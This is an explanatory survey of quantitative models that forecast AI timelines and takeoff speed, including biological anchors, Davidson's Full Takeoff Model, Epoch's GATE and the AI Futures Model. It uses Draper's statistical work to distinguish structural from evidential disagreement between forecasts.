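# Structural and evidential disagreement among models of AI compute growth and takeoff

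## What it means for two forecasting models to disagree

A forecasting model of AI progress is a set of equations that uses assumptions about computing power, research effort and the difficulty of the goal to predict when AI will reach some level of capability, or how fast its capability will grow. Researchers have published several since 2020. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the group's own models with earlier ones, and the central estimates range from 2027 or 2028 to 2050.

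When two models forecast different dates, a reader cannot tell from the dates alone whether more data would resolve the disagreement. The modellers may have put different growth rates into similar equations, in which case a better measurement would bring their forecasts closer together. Or they may have used different equations, and their forecasts could differ by a decade even if they agreed on every existing measurement. Disagreements often have both causes.

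### Compute, efficiency and takeoff

Many of these models start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put its growth for leading models at roughly four to six times a year since 2010. (Language models drafted most of the prose of this RAND survey and the authors checked it, so it serves better as a guide to the literature than as evidence in its own right.)

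Developers also learn to do more with the same computation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of capability needs, and effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows fourfold in a year and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold. Modellers can then treat hardware and software as one quantity and estimate when it will reach the level that some capability requires. To do this, they have to assume that a tenfold gain in software is worth exactly as much as a tenfold gain in hardware.

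AI systems can help with AI research. Better AI speeds up the search for more efficient methods, which raise effective compute, and more effective compute yields better AI. But each improvement may take more research effort than the last as the easy ideas run out, and experiments also need compute, which extra researchers (human or artificial) cannot supply. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how strong the feedback is relative to these limits. The AI Futures Project's simulations include explosive growth within months and also runs in which progress stalls until more hardware arrives.

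Takeoff is the period between an early and a late stage of AI capability, and modellers choose different stages. Sarma and colleagues describe it as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. The AI Futures Project often counts from the automated coder (an AI that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff) to superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). So a two-year takeoff in one model is not necessarily slower than a one-year takeoff in another.

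### Structure, inputs and evidence

Statisticians met the same difficulty well before anyone built these models. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1987), in *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, proposed methods for carrying the uncertainty of the modelling step through to the final decision. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, then split a model into structural assumptions, such as the shape of a curve, and parameters, whose meaning is specific to that structure. For a forecast, the idea comes to this:

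Y = M(x), with x inferred from E

Here Y is the forecast. M is the structure, which means the equations and causal links and also whatever the modeller left out. The inputs x are the growth rates, thresholds and starting values, and E is the evidence behind them. (Draper's own letters differ: he writes S for the structure, θ for the parameters and x for the data.)

Structural disagreement is the difference that remains between two models' forecasts when modellers give both models the same evidence and use them to answer the same question. Modellers can also get different forecasts from a single model by giving it different evidence, and that difference is evidential disagreement.

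Anna and Ben are forecasting when AI will gain a capability that needs a thousand times today's effective compute. Both assume steady growth, so they divide the logarithm of 1,000 by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Anna has data showing tenfold growth a year and gets three years, while Ben has data showing fourfold growth and gets about five. Their disagreement is evidential because it would vanish if they pooled their data and settled on one growth rate. Similarly, the date forecast by the Full Takeoff Model, an early model of AI-driven research, moved from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s when people reran the model with newer data.

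Suppose Clara accepts Anna's data but assumes that AI will speed up AI research. In her model, the first tenfold increase takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Three tenfold increases therefore take 1 + ½ + ¼ years, or a year and nine months. If the feedback has not started yet, her model fits the past data exactly as well as Anna's. Their disagreement is structural, and pooling the existing data would not resolve it.

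Real disagreements mix differences in inputs with differences in structure, and separating them requires running every model on the same set of scenarios. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford did this with ten econometric models of the world oil price and twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Draper later analyzed the forecasts for 1986, giving the models equal weight and weighting the scenarios by how many unusual conditions each required. About 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, 40% from differences between models run on the same scenario, and 20% from the error that would remain with both model and scenario fixed. These percentages are rough because Draper had to guess the size of that error, which the forum had never estimated.

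Draper's figures also show that the size of a structural gap depends on the scenario. Under the most optimistic scenario, the ten models averaged $29 a barrel, with a standard deviation of $5. Under a scenario that combined rigid demand with a sudden drop in OPEC's production, the same ten models averaged $121, with a standard deviation of $67. Equations that nearly agree on ordinary inputs may give very different results on extreme ones, and forecasts of takeoff involve fairly extreme inputs.

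In the forum's reference scenario, the models' price predictions for 1986 ranged from roughly $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The range reflected differences between the models but left out uncertainty about their inputs. According to Draper, the opposite omission is more common in statistics. Analysts search for one best structure, treat it as known, and report only the remaining uncertainty. A date range from a single AI model has this limitation. It can cover every input its authors thought plausible without covering the possibility that they chose the wrong equations.

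### Gaps that come from somewhere else

Some gaps between published dates have little to do with evidence or structure. The most common reason is probably that the forecasts are about different events. In the range of 2027 to 2050 quoted above, the 2050 figure is Ajeya Cotra's median for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. The 2027–28 figure is for a superhuman coder, a system that only has to outperform a company's best programmers at their own work, so someone could believe both forecasts without contradiction.

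This effect can be large in surveys. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This explanation seems incomplete, because the AI Futures Project describes the later event as all occupations becoming fully *automatable*, which sounds like a question of feasibility. Some of the gap may reflect the wording of the question rather than a considered view about the order of events. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even for a single definition.

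Two models can also appear to disagree because their results are summarised differently. Modellers often run a model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and report the median date. They may also run it once with every input set to its median. These procedures can give different dates, so comparing one model's median date with the date from another's single run can show a gap even when the models are identical.

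Forecasts can also differ because of judgement added after a model is run. Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Project's model, moved his median from late 2030 to mid 2032 after seeing its output, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. His published date is therefore the model's output plus an adjustment, so two people could use identical equations and inputs and still publish different years. The adjustment can also hide a structural disagreement, since a modeller worried about data shortages might instead have written an equation for them.

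Finally, the program may not compute what its authors intended. While revising the model behind its scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project found a bug in how the program interpolated AI's speed-up of research between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. The old values for that period were much higher than the new model's. The group attributes half of the difference to the bug and half to a deliberately chosen, more optimistic method of interpolation. Only the second half is a structural disagreement, and an outsider could not have separated the two by comparing the models' outputs.

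### Why the line is hard to draw

A parameter has meaning only inside a structure, so a model's equations and its numbers can't be cleanly separated. Alan Gelfand and Bani Mallick made this point in the discussion printed with Draper's paper, and Draper agreed. For example, two standard regression equations, the logit and the probit, can both have a coefficient called β for the same variable in the same data, but the two coefficients mean quite different things. Copying the value from one equation into the other would put a wrong number in the second equation instead of giving both the same evidence.

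The same thing happens with models that forecast AI progress. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To forecast an automated coder from time horizons, the AI Futures Project's model needs a curve for their growth and a horizon long enough to count as full automation of coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the model, tried replacing a curve that steepens over time with a plain exponential while keeping his other inputs fixed. He then doubted that he should keep them fixed, because a different curve goes with a different reading of what a horizon length means. If he is right, a horizon of one month is not quite the same input under the two curves.

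Omissions also blur the line between structural disagreement and disagreement over a parameter's value. Dennis Lindley observed in the same discussion of Draper's paper that a regression without certain variables is the larger regression with their coefficients set to zero. Leaving a factor out of a model therefore amounts to assuming, with complete confidence, that its effect is zero. The *AI 2027* model did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research, so a permanent doubling of research productivity would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The AI Futures Project says it had not realised it was assuming this. The flaw can be described as a missing term in the equations, which makes the dispute with the later model sound structural, or as a term for diminishing returns with its strength set to zero, which makes it sound like a dispute over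 a number.

In his comment on Draper, John Pratt held that structural uncertainty differs from parametric uncertainty only in analytical form, not in kind. An example in Draper's own paper supports him well. George Box and George Tiao wrote a family of error distributions indexed by a single number. One value gives the normal curve, another gives the more sharply peaked double exponential, and the limit gives a flat distribution. This turned a choice among structures into a parameter to estimate. Gelfand and Mallick resisted this conclusion, arguing that the ordinary parameters still have no interpretation until one fixes the structure.

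Pratt seems right that algebra cannot separate structural from evidential disagreements. But rewriting an assumption as a coefficient does not produce any data about the coefficient. If nobody has evidence on how fast returns to AI research will diminish once AI does the research, forecasters who disagree about that rate will be no closer to agreement after making it a coefficient. This is a reason to define a disagreement as structural if it persists when forecasters share the same evidence, regardless of where the assumption appears in a model. Under this definition, a structural disagreement can become evidential when somebody finds a way to measure the disputed quantity.

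A changed input may reflect a revised judgment rather than new evidence. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values rest on empirical data and the rest are intuitive guesses. When it replaced the *AI 2027* model, revised parameter estimates moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder about a year later. The group attributed 0.6 years of that delay to slower progress on METR's measure than its old values had implied, but it gives no such observation for the rest.

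Two forecasters may therefore share the same evidence and equations but still use different inputs, because they draw different conclusions from E when they estimate x. Such a disagreement is neither clearly structural nor clearly evidential. It is common if Sarma and colleagues are right that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A measurement could in principle resolve the disagreement, but until someone makes it, the disagreement will behave much like a structural one.

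### What each kind of gap calls for

Measurement can help resolve an evidential disagreement. For example, if two forecasts differ because they use different estimates of how fast training compute is growing, the sensible response is to measure the growth rate. More data of the usual kind may not help at all with a structural disagreement, which requires either an argument about which equations are reasonable or observations under conditions where the competing models make different predictions.

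Draper's analysis of the space shuttle Challenger shows why. The shuttle exploded in January 1986 after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The night before, engineers and managers had discussed whether cold weather made the joints' rubber O-rings more likely to fail. The forecast temperature was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had taken off below 53°F. Draper fitted six equations to the record of those flights. Five of them made O-ring erosion depend on temperature, and over the range of past launches their curves nearly coincided. At 31°F they did not. The median probability of erosion in a given joint was 0.69 under one equation and practically 1 under another. (The sixth equation, with no temperature effect, gave 0.05, but the data told heavily against it.)

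Michael Lavine, commenting on the paper, asked what would happen with unlimited further launches above 53°F. The calculation would settle on whichever of the six equations best fitted the warm flights, and its uncertainty about 31°F would disappear, even though the launches had provided no evidence of how O-rings behave in the cold. Draper answered that analysts should consider more and finer alternatives as data accumulate. He told a different critic that the evidence missing that night was engineering studies of how O-rings lose their resilience between 53°F and 31°F. A few such tests would have been more informative about the risk at 31°F than many more warm launches.

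One might hope to avoid all this by averaging the models. Draper recommended a version of it, with each structure weighted by its plausibility given the data. David Cox was unconvinced. He had presented eleven models in a 1988 report on the future incidence of AIDS, with two pages of discussion of their merits, and he thought that probabilities for the models would have imported "an air of bogus quantification". Whatever the merits of averaging for someone who must act on a single number, it is no help in finding out why the numbers differ. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts diverge about facts, about theoretical models or about values, and an average hides exactly that. (A difference in values need not show up in the forecasts at all, since two officials can accept the same date and want different policies.)

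Among AI forecasts, takeoff forecasts most resemble a launch at 31 degrees. They predict how research will go once AI does all of it, but the historical data come mostly from years in which people did it. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote, in the AI Futures Project's account, that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values, and that he expected little evidence on the question within the following year. The group also reported that improvements to its modelling had changed its views on timelines more than new data had. This is one group's description of its own revision, so it is weak evidence of how much of the difference between separately built models is structural.

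## How the main models turn inputs into forecasts

Most models of AI timelines project effective compute forward to the threshold at which AI should gain a given ability. They differ mainly in how they set this threshold and in whether AI speeds up progress toward it.

### Thresholds from brains and from text

The oldest thresholds are based on the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good track record. That seems generous, since Moravec's first prediction was wrong and the date of his second is still years away.

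Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, written in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced the compute needed to run a system comparable to the brain with the compute needed to train one. She estimated the training requirement, converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of compute, and projected when a training run would be large enough. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives her median requirement as 10^35 operations, compared with about 10^24 for GPT-4. She later moved her median date from 2050 to about 2040. Her original calculation does not include AI speeding up AI research.

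In 2023 the research organisation Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which bases its estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain. Scaling laws relate a language model's training compute to how well it predicts text. Epoch used them to calculate how much compute it would take to train a model whose text is so human-like that a judge would need a very long passage to tell the difference. The result is closer to an upper bound than to a best guess, because developers may find a way to reach the same ability with less compute than it takes to imitate people word for word. This model also leaves out any contribution by AI to its own development.

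### A growth law for research

Once AI does help with research, the modeller needs a rule for how much better technology gets when more research goes into it. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, both described below, take the rule from a branch of economics called semi-endogenous growth theory. In the version in *GATE* (2025), which goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, software efficiency S changes as follows:

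growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is research effort, and θ is a constant that matches the equation to the current rate of progress. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If it is positive, researchers find the easy ideas first, so the same effort yields less and less. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because when the number of researchers doubles, they partly duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

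If φ and λ both equal 1, doubling software efficiency while effort stays the same halves the growth rate, so effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep growth steady. More generally, if effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at λ/φ times that rate. Forecasters often write this ratio as r. The theory is only *semi*-endogenous because, with φ positive, research inside the model cannot sustain steady growth unless something keeps adding to the effort.

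If hardware is fixed and AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−φ). With λ = 1, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before if φ is 0.5, and twice as long if φ is 2. This simple model produces a software intelligence explosion, which means self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone, only if r is greater than 1. The calculation leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and much of the disagreement among modellers is about how to include it.

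### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, released the Full Takeoff Model in January 2023. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines Cotra's framework with economic models of automation such as the one by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. It is meant to predict the length of takeoff, which Davidson defines as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it.

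For the upper end, Davidson kept a brain-based requirement, with a default of 10^36 operations using 2022 algorithms. For the lower end, he made a new estimate, expressed as the effective FLOP gap, which is the ratio between the compute needed for 100% automation and the compute needed for 20%. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) Astral Codex Ten describes the considerations behind this estimate. Existing AI is about eleven or twelve powers of ten below the requirement and seems far from doing 20% of jobs, which caps the gap at around nine. Human brains differ in size by less than one power of ten, and people at the lower end can do plenty of jobs, which suggests a smaller gap. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are about two powers apart, and the step from 20% to 100% looks bigger than that. Davidson settled on a range from one to nine powers of ten, with most weight around four. None of these considerations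 measures the gap, so it's best to treat the number as a judgement.

In each time step, the model calculates what share of tasks AI can do by comparing the largest training run with the training requirements for automating tasks. That share enters separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, with AI doing the automated tasks and people moving to the rest. Better chips and algorithms then make the next training run more powerful, and economic growth funds a bigger one. When AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, investors "wake up" and sharply increase spending, at a rate Davidson based partly on wartime munitions production.

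The production functions have a constant elasticity of substitution. A parameter ρ sets how well abundant work on one task can make up for scarce work on another, and the elasticity itself equals 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = 1 tasks are perfect substitutes, and when ρ is negative the scarce ones hold back the total. Davidson used −0.5 as the value from the most similar economic settings, which makes the elasticity two thirds. Imagine an economy of equally important tasks in which AI does a share f at unlimited speed while people carry on with the rest as before. Output can then rise at most by a factor of

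(1 − f)^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, automating half the tasks raises output at most fourfold, and automating 90% raises it at most a hundredfold. The gains are larger if people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, but output still has a ceiling until every task is automated.

The other important quantity is the number of AI researchers. Davidson gave a rough calculation, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, for the moment when AI can do everything. If 20,000 people now double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose that by then diminishing returns make it take a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years. A company that has just spent four months training its AI on 10^32 operations could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of its training computers. They would finish the work in about two weeks (Davidson put it at roughly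 a month) if none of them ever had to wait for anything. Because that condition is so implausible, the full model includes ρ and a penalty for working in parallel.

Sources give different dates for the model's result. The *Description* reports a median of 2045 for full automation of cognitive work and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. Both medians come from a Monte Carlo analysis, which, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, used 10,000 random draws of the inputs. The AI Futures Project quotes 2040 for the settings Davidson chose, and Astral Codex Ten quotes 2043. The 2040 and 2045 dates probably differ because the first comes from a single run and the second is the median of many.

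### Objections to the Full Takeoff Model

In Davidson's code, assuming that the hardest tasks need more compute can, oddly, lower the requirement for the easiest ones. The code divides the FLOP gap, measured in powers of ten, into seven equal steps and places each level of automation a fixed number of steps below full automation: four for 50%, seven for 20% and nine and a half for 5%. With the default values, 20% automation needs 10^32 operations and 5% needs about 10^30.6. Suppose a user thinks the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson assumed, but keeps the default for 20% automation. They raise the requirement for full automation to 10^39 and the gap to seven powers of ten. The requirement for 5% automation then drops to 10^29.5, and the model's investor "wake-up", when investment starts growing faster, comes about two and a half years earlier.

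Davidson's defence is that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, we should expect them to be more bunched below it too. This is a reasonable default. But someone who thinks language models will handle the first fifth of cognitive work, while the rest needs much more training compute, cannot express that view by changing the inputs. They would have to rewrite the code, so their disagreement with Davidson is structural even though it starts from a single requirement.

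A similar difficulty affects one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a fixed difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier. In the model, a wider gap between the 20% mark and full automation puts the 20% mark lower, so AI starts to help sooner. But this applies to the real world only if whatever makes takeoff slow leaves the other inputs unchanged. If takeoff is slow because some tasks are persistent bottlenecks, those bottlenecks might also make AI worse at replacing researchers. Widening the gap to seven powers of ten, lowering ρ for research to −1.25 and removing the model's option to trade training compute for running compute makes full automation arrive later.

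According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a more basic objection. They think someone may find a kind of AI that works much better than deep learning, and that calculations based on today's relation between compute and ability would then hardly matter. Davidson's report mostly assumes this won't happen, an assumption that is hard to avoid in a model that ranks every AI system by its effective compute.

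### GATE

Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model before publishing its own in March 2025. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and it covers the whole economy, with AI development as one part. Like the Full Takeoff Model, it has a compute requirement for full automation and a FLOP gap, but it connects them with a simpler formula. Write C for the size of the largest training run, T for the size that full automation needs and Δ for the gap in powers of ten. Between the two ends of the gap,

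share of tasks automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log C − log(T/10^Δ)] / Δ

where f₀ is the share already automated and the logarithms are to base 10. With T at 10^36, a gap of four and f₀ near zero, a run of 10^33 operations automates a quarter of all tasks and a run of 10^34 automates half.

C includes an allowance for inference, the compute spent on running a trained system. Letting a system work longer on a problem can partly make up for a smaller training run. In *GATE*'s example, a hundredfold increase in inference compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. *GATE* allows this substitution only over a few powers of ten.

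The model then divides the available compute into "digital workers", each with enough of it to do one person's work on a given task. Digital workers and people add up one for one, and a production function with ρ below zero combines the tasks into total output. An imaginary planner splits this output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research so as to maximise the long-run welfare of a typical household. The research follows the growth law above, with one addition to represent physical and mathematical limits. GATE multiplies the growth rate of software by

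(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

in which S₀ is the starting efficiency and S_max the best that is possible. Halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, a given effort achieves half of what it otherwise would.

Unlike in Davidson's model, R in GATE is money. GATE uses total research spending to avoid tracking how much of the work people do and how much AI does, and it suggests lowering λ if one thinks human researchers will remain a bottleneck. As a result, AI speeds up AI research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend. In GATE's equations, an AI company gets no direct benefit when its own systems start doing its research. The AI Futures Project describes both GATE and the Full Takeoff Model as splitting AI research into tasks and automating them one after another. This fits Davidson's model, but GATE applies the split to the production of goods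 and services instead.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed GATE for its makers in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought it was better than earlier models at representing how AI revenue funds more chip factories. But he could not tell how it handled what he considered the most important questions about takeoff: how returns to software research fall near the limits, how AI gets better at research as training grows, and whether AI could speed up the building of factories. As far as he could see, its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, and he called them fatal. He also noted that GATE has no separate category for compute used in research experiments, which he believed was larger than the compute used for training or for useful inference. When he ran the model online, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median.

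Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, and his complaint about limits looks too strong, since GATE has an explicit formula for them. His main objection holds up better, because once a training run passes T, the share of automated tasks stays at 100% and the compute needed per digital worker stops falling, so additional training has no effect. GATE can therefore represent very many workers as good as people, but not a worker with an idea that no number of people would have had.

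Epoch AI's post on *GATE* (2025) acknowledges several limitations and recommends treating the results as a qualitative description of the dynamics rather than as precise predictions. With the default inputs, GATE's planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch calls this unrealistic and links it to the assumption that AI without a body can perfectly replace human labour in every task. The planner's foresight must also contribute, since it knows from the start what AI will be worth, whereas Davidson's investors do not react until AI is already doing some of the work. Users can switch on an extra module in which investors are uncertain and learn as they go, which Epoch expects to reduce early investment.

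### Davidson and Houlden's software-only model

Greenblatt's questions and Davidson's later work both concern what happens once AI does AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from empirical evidence that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden modeled the speed and size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

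Their model starts at about the point when AI can replace researchers, so it needs no threshold for that. It holds hardware fixed and models only the loop in which better software leads to more AI research, which improves software further. Whether the loop accelerates depends on r, which they estimated chiefly from how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. They then adjusted r upwards because research also makes AI more capable at the same compute, which these figures omit. They expressed all these gains as the number of additional workers that would be equally useful.

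The size of the explosion depends a lot on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which nobody has measured. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how much more efficient than the brain AI could become, then asked reviewers to check the results. Under criticism, one of the authors conceded that it was "totally fair" to say the real uncertainty was much wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more probable. The reported spread of outcomes is therefore too narrow, at least at the upper end, even if the equations are correct.

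### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project combined the periods before and after automated research in a single model. The model's threshold is the effective compute at which an automated coder should arrive. The group dropped brain comparisons as a way to set this threshold, arguing that benchmark trends had become better evidence, and instead extrapolates METR's time horizons. Since August 2026 it has also used trends in revenue and in coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers). In the original definition, an automated coder working alone in the present-day company, on 5% of its compute, would be as productive as all the company's human coders working without AI.

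The model tracks two abilities, coding and "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions and interpreting results. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how quickly a company can run experiments, and taste determines how much it learns from each one. The rate of experiments and taste together determine research effort, which improves software, but by less as ideas get harder to find. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, and more effective compute raises both abilities.

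A simple formula from METR (2026) shows what it means for coding to be only one of several inputs. If AI multiplies the amount of code produced by M, and coding takes up a share β of researchers' time, their output rises by a factor of

U = M^β

With eight times as much code and β at one half, output rises about 2.8 times. This form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, and METR describes it as similar to what the AI Futures Project assumes for labour and compute. With the same numbers, a production function using Davidson's ρ of −0.5 gives about 2.2, so it would be hard to tell the two apart using evidence from this stage. With a thousand times as much code, though, the first gives 32, while the second stays below 4 however much code is added. The choice of function therefore has little effect on forecasts of next year's research but a very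 large effect on forecasts of what happens after full automation.

The AI Futures Project divides the future into stages but uses the same equations throughout. The stage after the automated coder ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows progress. The last stage leads to superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best human in virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

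To find out whether this last stage speeds up by itself, the group isolates taste. It supposes that coding and compute stand still and calculates how long each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes compared with the one before. In terms of the simple growth law the ratio is

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

so b is below 1 exactly when r is above 1. The group builds its own version from three estimates: how much more value a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. With median inputs b is about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and there is no explosion from taste alone. In 38% of simulations the doublings do get faster. Takeoff can still be quick when b is above 1, since the full model also has growing compute and better coding.

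### Why model research taste?

Davidson and Houlden did not model taste as a separate quantity. The AI Futures Project does, because a company with a fixed supply of experiment compute gains less and less from faster coding. Once its computers are fully occupied, it can go faster only by choosing better experiments, so the group expects improvements in taste to drive any software intelligence explosion. It also considers taste a more natural unit than a number of parallel workers, since a thousand average researchers may not make up for one who knows which experiment to run. Its model also includes the years before full automation, so it supplies starting conditions and compute growth that Davidson and Houlden had to add by separate adjustments or leave out.

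These seem good reasons for putting taste into the equations, but the evidence is weak. Software efficiency has a record that one can try to measure, while in December 2025 taste had almost none. The group estimated its rate of improvement from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had reported preliminary results from an organisation called P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 equalled expert humans on taste in tasks with checkable answers. Eli Lifland slightly raised his estimate of taste's improvement in response. The results are a start on measuring taste, though such tasks may not closely resemble choosing a research direction.

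The same update added a delay before a better training method takes effect, because someone must first train a system with it. The model now simulates the leading company's training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

The model still leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which are the loops that Davidson and Epoch took the most trouble over. Its authors correct for the omission by hand. In December, Lifland's version gave a 43% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in under three years, and he raised this to 60%, largely because of hardware and economic automation. For a takeoff of under one year he only moved from 26% to 30%, since factories take time to build. Brendan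 Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, limited the length of takeoff in each of his simulations to two, five or ten years or left it unlimited, with equal chances. (He measures to a somewhat earlier milestone than superintelligence.)

### Shared ancestry

The models are only partly independent. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model estimate the compute required for full automation by the same method as biological anchors, and GATE credits Davidson for the FLOP gap. If compute comparisons with the brain are a poor guide to what AI needs, all three share the error, so their use of such a threshold is not three separate pieces of evidence for it. The growth law also has a common source in Jones's work. The AI Futures Model replaced the brain comparison but still projects effective compute towards a threshold.

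According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra brought her date forward to 2040 partly because she found Davidson's report convincing. His model had started from her framework and added feedback from AI research, which should make its date earlier than hers, but after her revision his date of 2043 was later.

### The models side by side

| Model and publication date | Target event | Threshold rule | Feedbacks included | Feedbacks omitted | Headline date |
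|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Transformative AI, with at least the Industrial Revolution's impact | Compute to train a brain-like system | None from AI to AI research | AI research, AI-driven growth | 2050; later about 2040 |
| Direct Approach (2023) | AI whose long texts pass for human work | Scaling laws for text prediction | None from AI to AI research | AI research, AI-driven growth | None without a separate compute projection |
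| Full Takeoff Model (January 2023) | AI that could do all cognitive tasks | Brain-based requirement plus FLOP gap | Software and hardware research, economic growth, investor wake-up | New tasks created by automation | 2040, 2043 or 2045, depending on the account |
| GATE (March 2025) | Automation of all labour tasks | Brain-based requirement plus FLOP gap | Economic growth into chips and research spending | AI's direct work on AI research; progress in other technologies | 2034 with median inputs |
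| AI Futures Model (December 2025; revised August 2026) | Automated coder, then later stages up to superintelligence | Time-horizon trend; since August 2026 also coding uplift and revenue | Automated coding, research taste | Hardware research, chip production, wider economy | Superhuman coder: December 2031; Kokotajlo's automated coder: late 2029 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Software progress after AI takes over AI research | None; starts near full automation of research | Software research | Growth in compute, hardware research | None |

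GATE's 2034 date and the Full Takeoff Model's 2040 date are the closest to being comparable, because both concern AI that could take over a whole range of work. But Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, while Epoch counts all labour because it assumes that software can replace physical work too. The 2034 date comes from the AI Futures Project's summary of GATE, and Epoch itself advises against reading precise forecasts out of the model.

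Neither date is comparable to one for an automated coder, which only has to replace programmers. The AI Futures Model's nearest equivalent to full automation is a later milestone, AI that can match or beat the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. In practice, the group requires that this AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months of preparation and a large technology company's resources. This is slightly easier than Davidson's target, which covers every cognitive task.

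The two coding dates in the table aren't directly comparable either. A superhuman coder has to be much faster and cheaper to run than an automated coder, which explains some of the gap between December 2031 and late 2029. The December 2031 date also uses Lifland's inputs, while late 2029 is Daniel Kokotajlo's own forecast. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had moved his median to mid-2028 by April 2026, partly because of a new version of METR's measurements.

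The takeoffs also end at different points. Davidson's 3.6-year takeoff ends when AI can do all cognitive work, and he guessed that superintelligence would follow one to twelve months later. To compare it with the AI Futures Project's takeoff, a reader has to assume what share of the world's cognitive work AI could do when it replaces a company's programmers, because the definition of an automated coder doesn't specify it.

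## Compute growth as an assumption and as a result

To project effective compute, a modeller needs to know how much computing power AI companies will have in each future year. Compute is exogenous if the modeller supplies these amounts as inputs, and endogenous if the model calculates them from equations for why people buy chips. A count of this year's chips is a better input when compute is exogenous, but it tests the equations when compute is endogenous, because the modeller can compare it with the amount the model calculated.

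### How each model sets compute

The AI Futures Model uses a compute series fixed in advance, which specifies how much compute the leading company has at each date. More capable AI speeds up software research in the model but doesn't change the compute series. Even if the simulated AI became immensely profitable, the company would have no more compute than the series specifies.

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending follows a simple rule that responds to AI progress, without investors weighing whether the spending is worthwhile. Investment in AI grows at a modest preset rate until the investor "wake-up", when AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, and at a faster preset rate afterwards. Davidson assumed both rates, but the model calculates when the faster one begins. The money buys compute and research, and each time step's output also determines how much capital and compute the next step starts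 with, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

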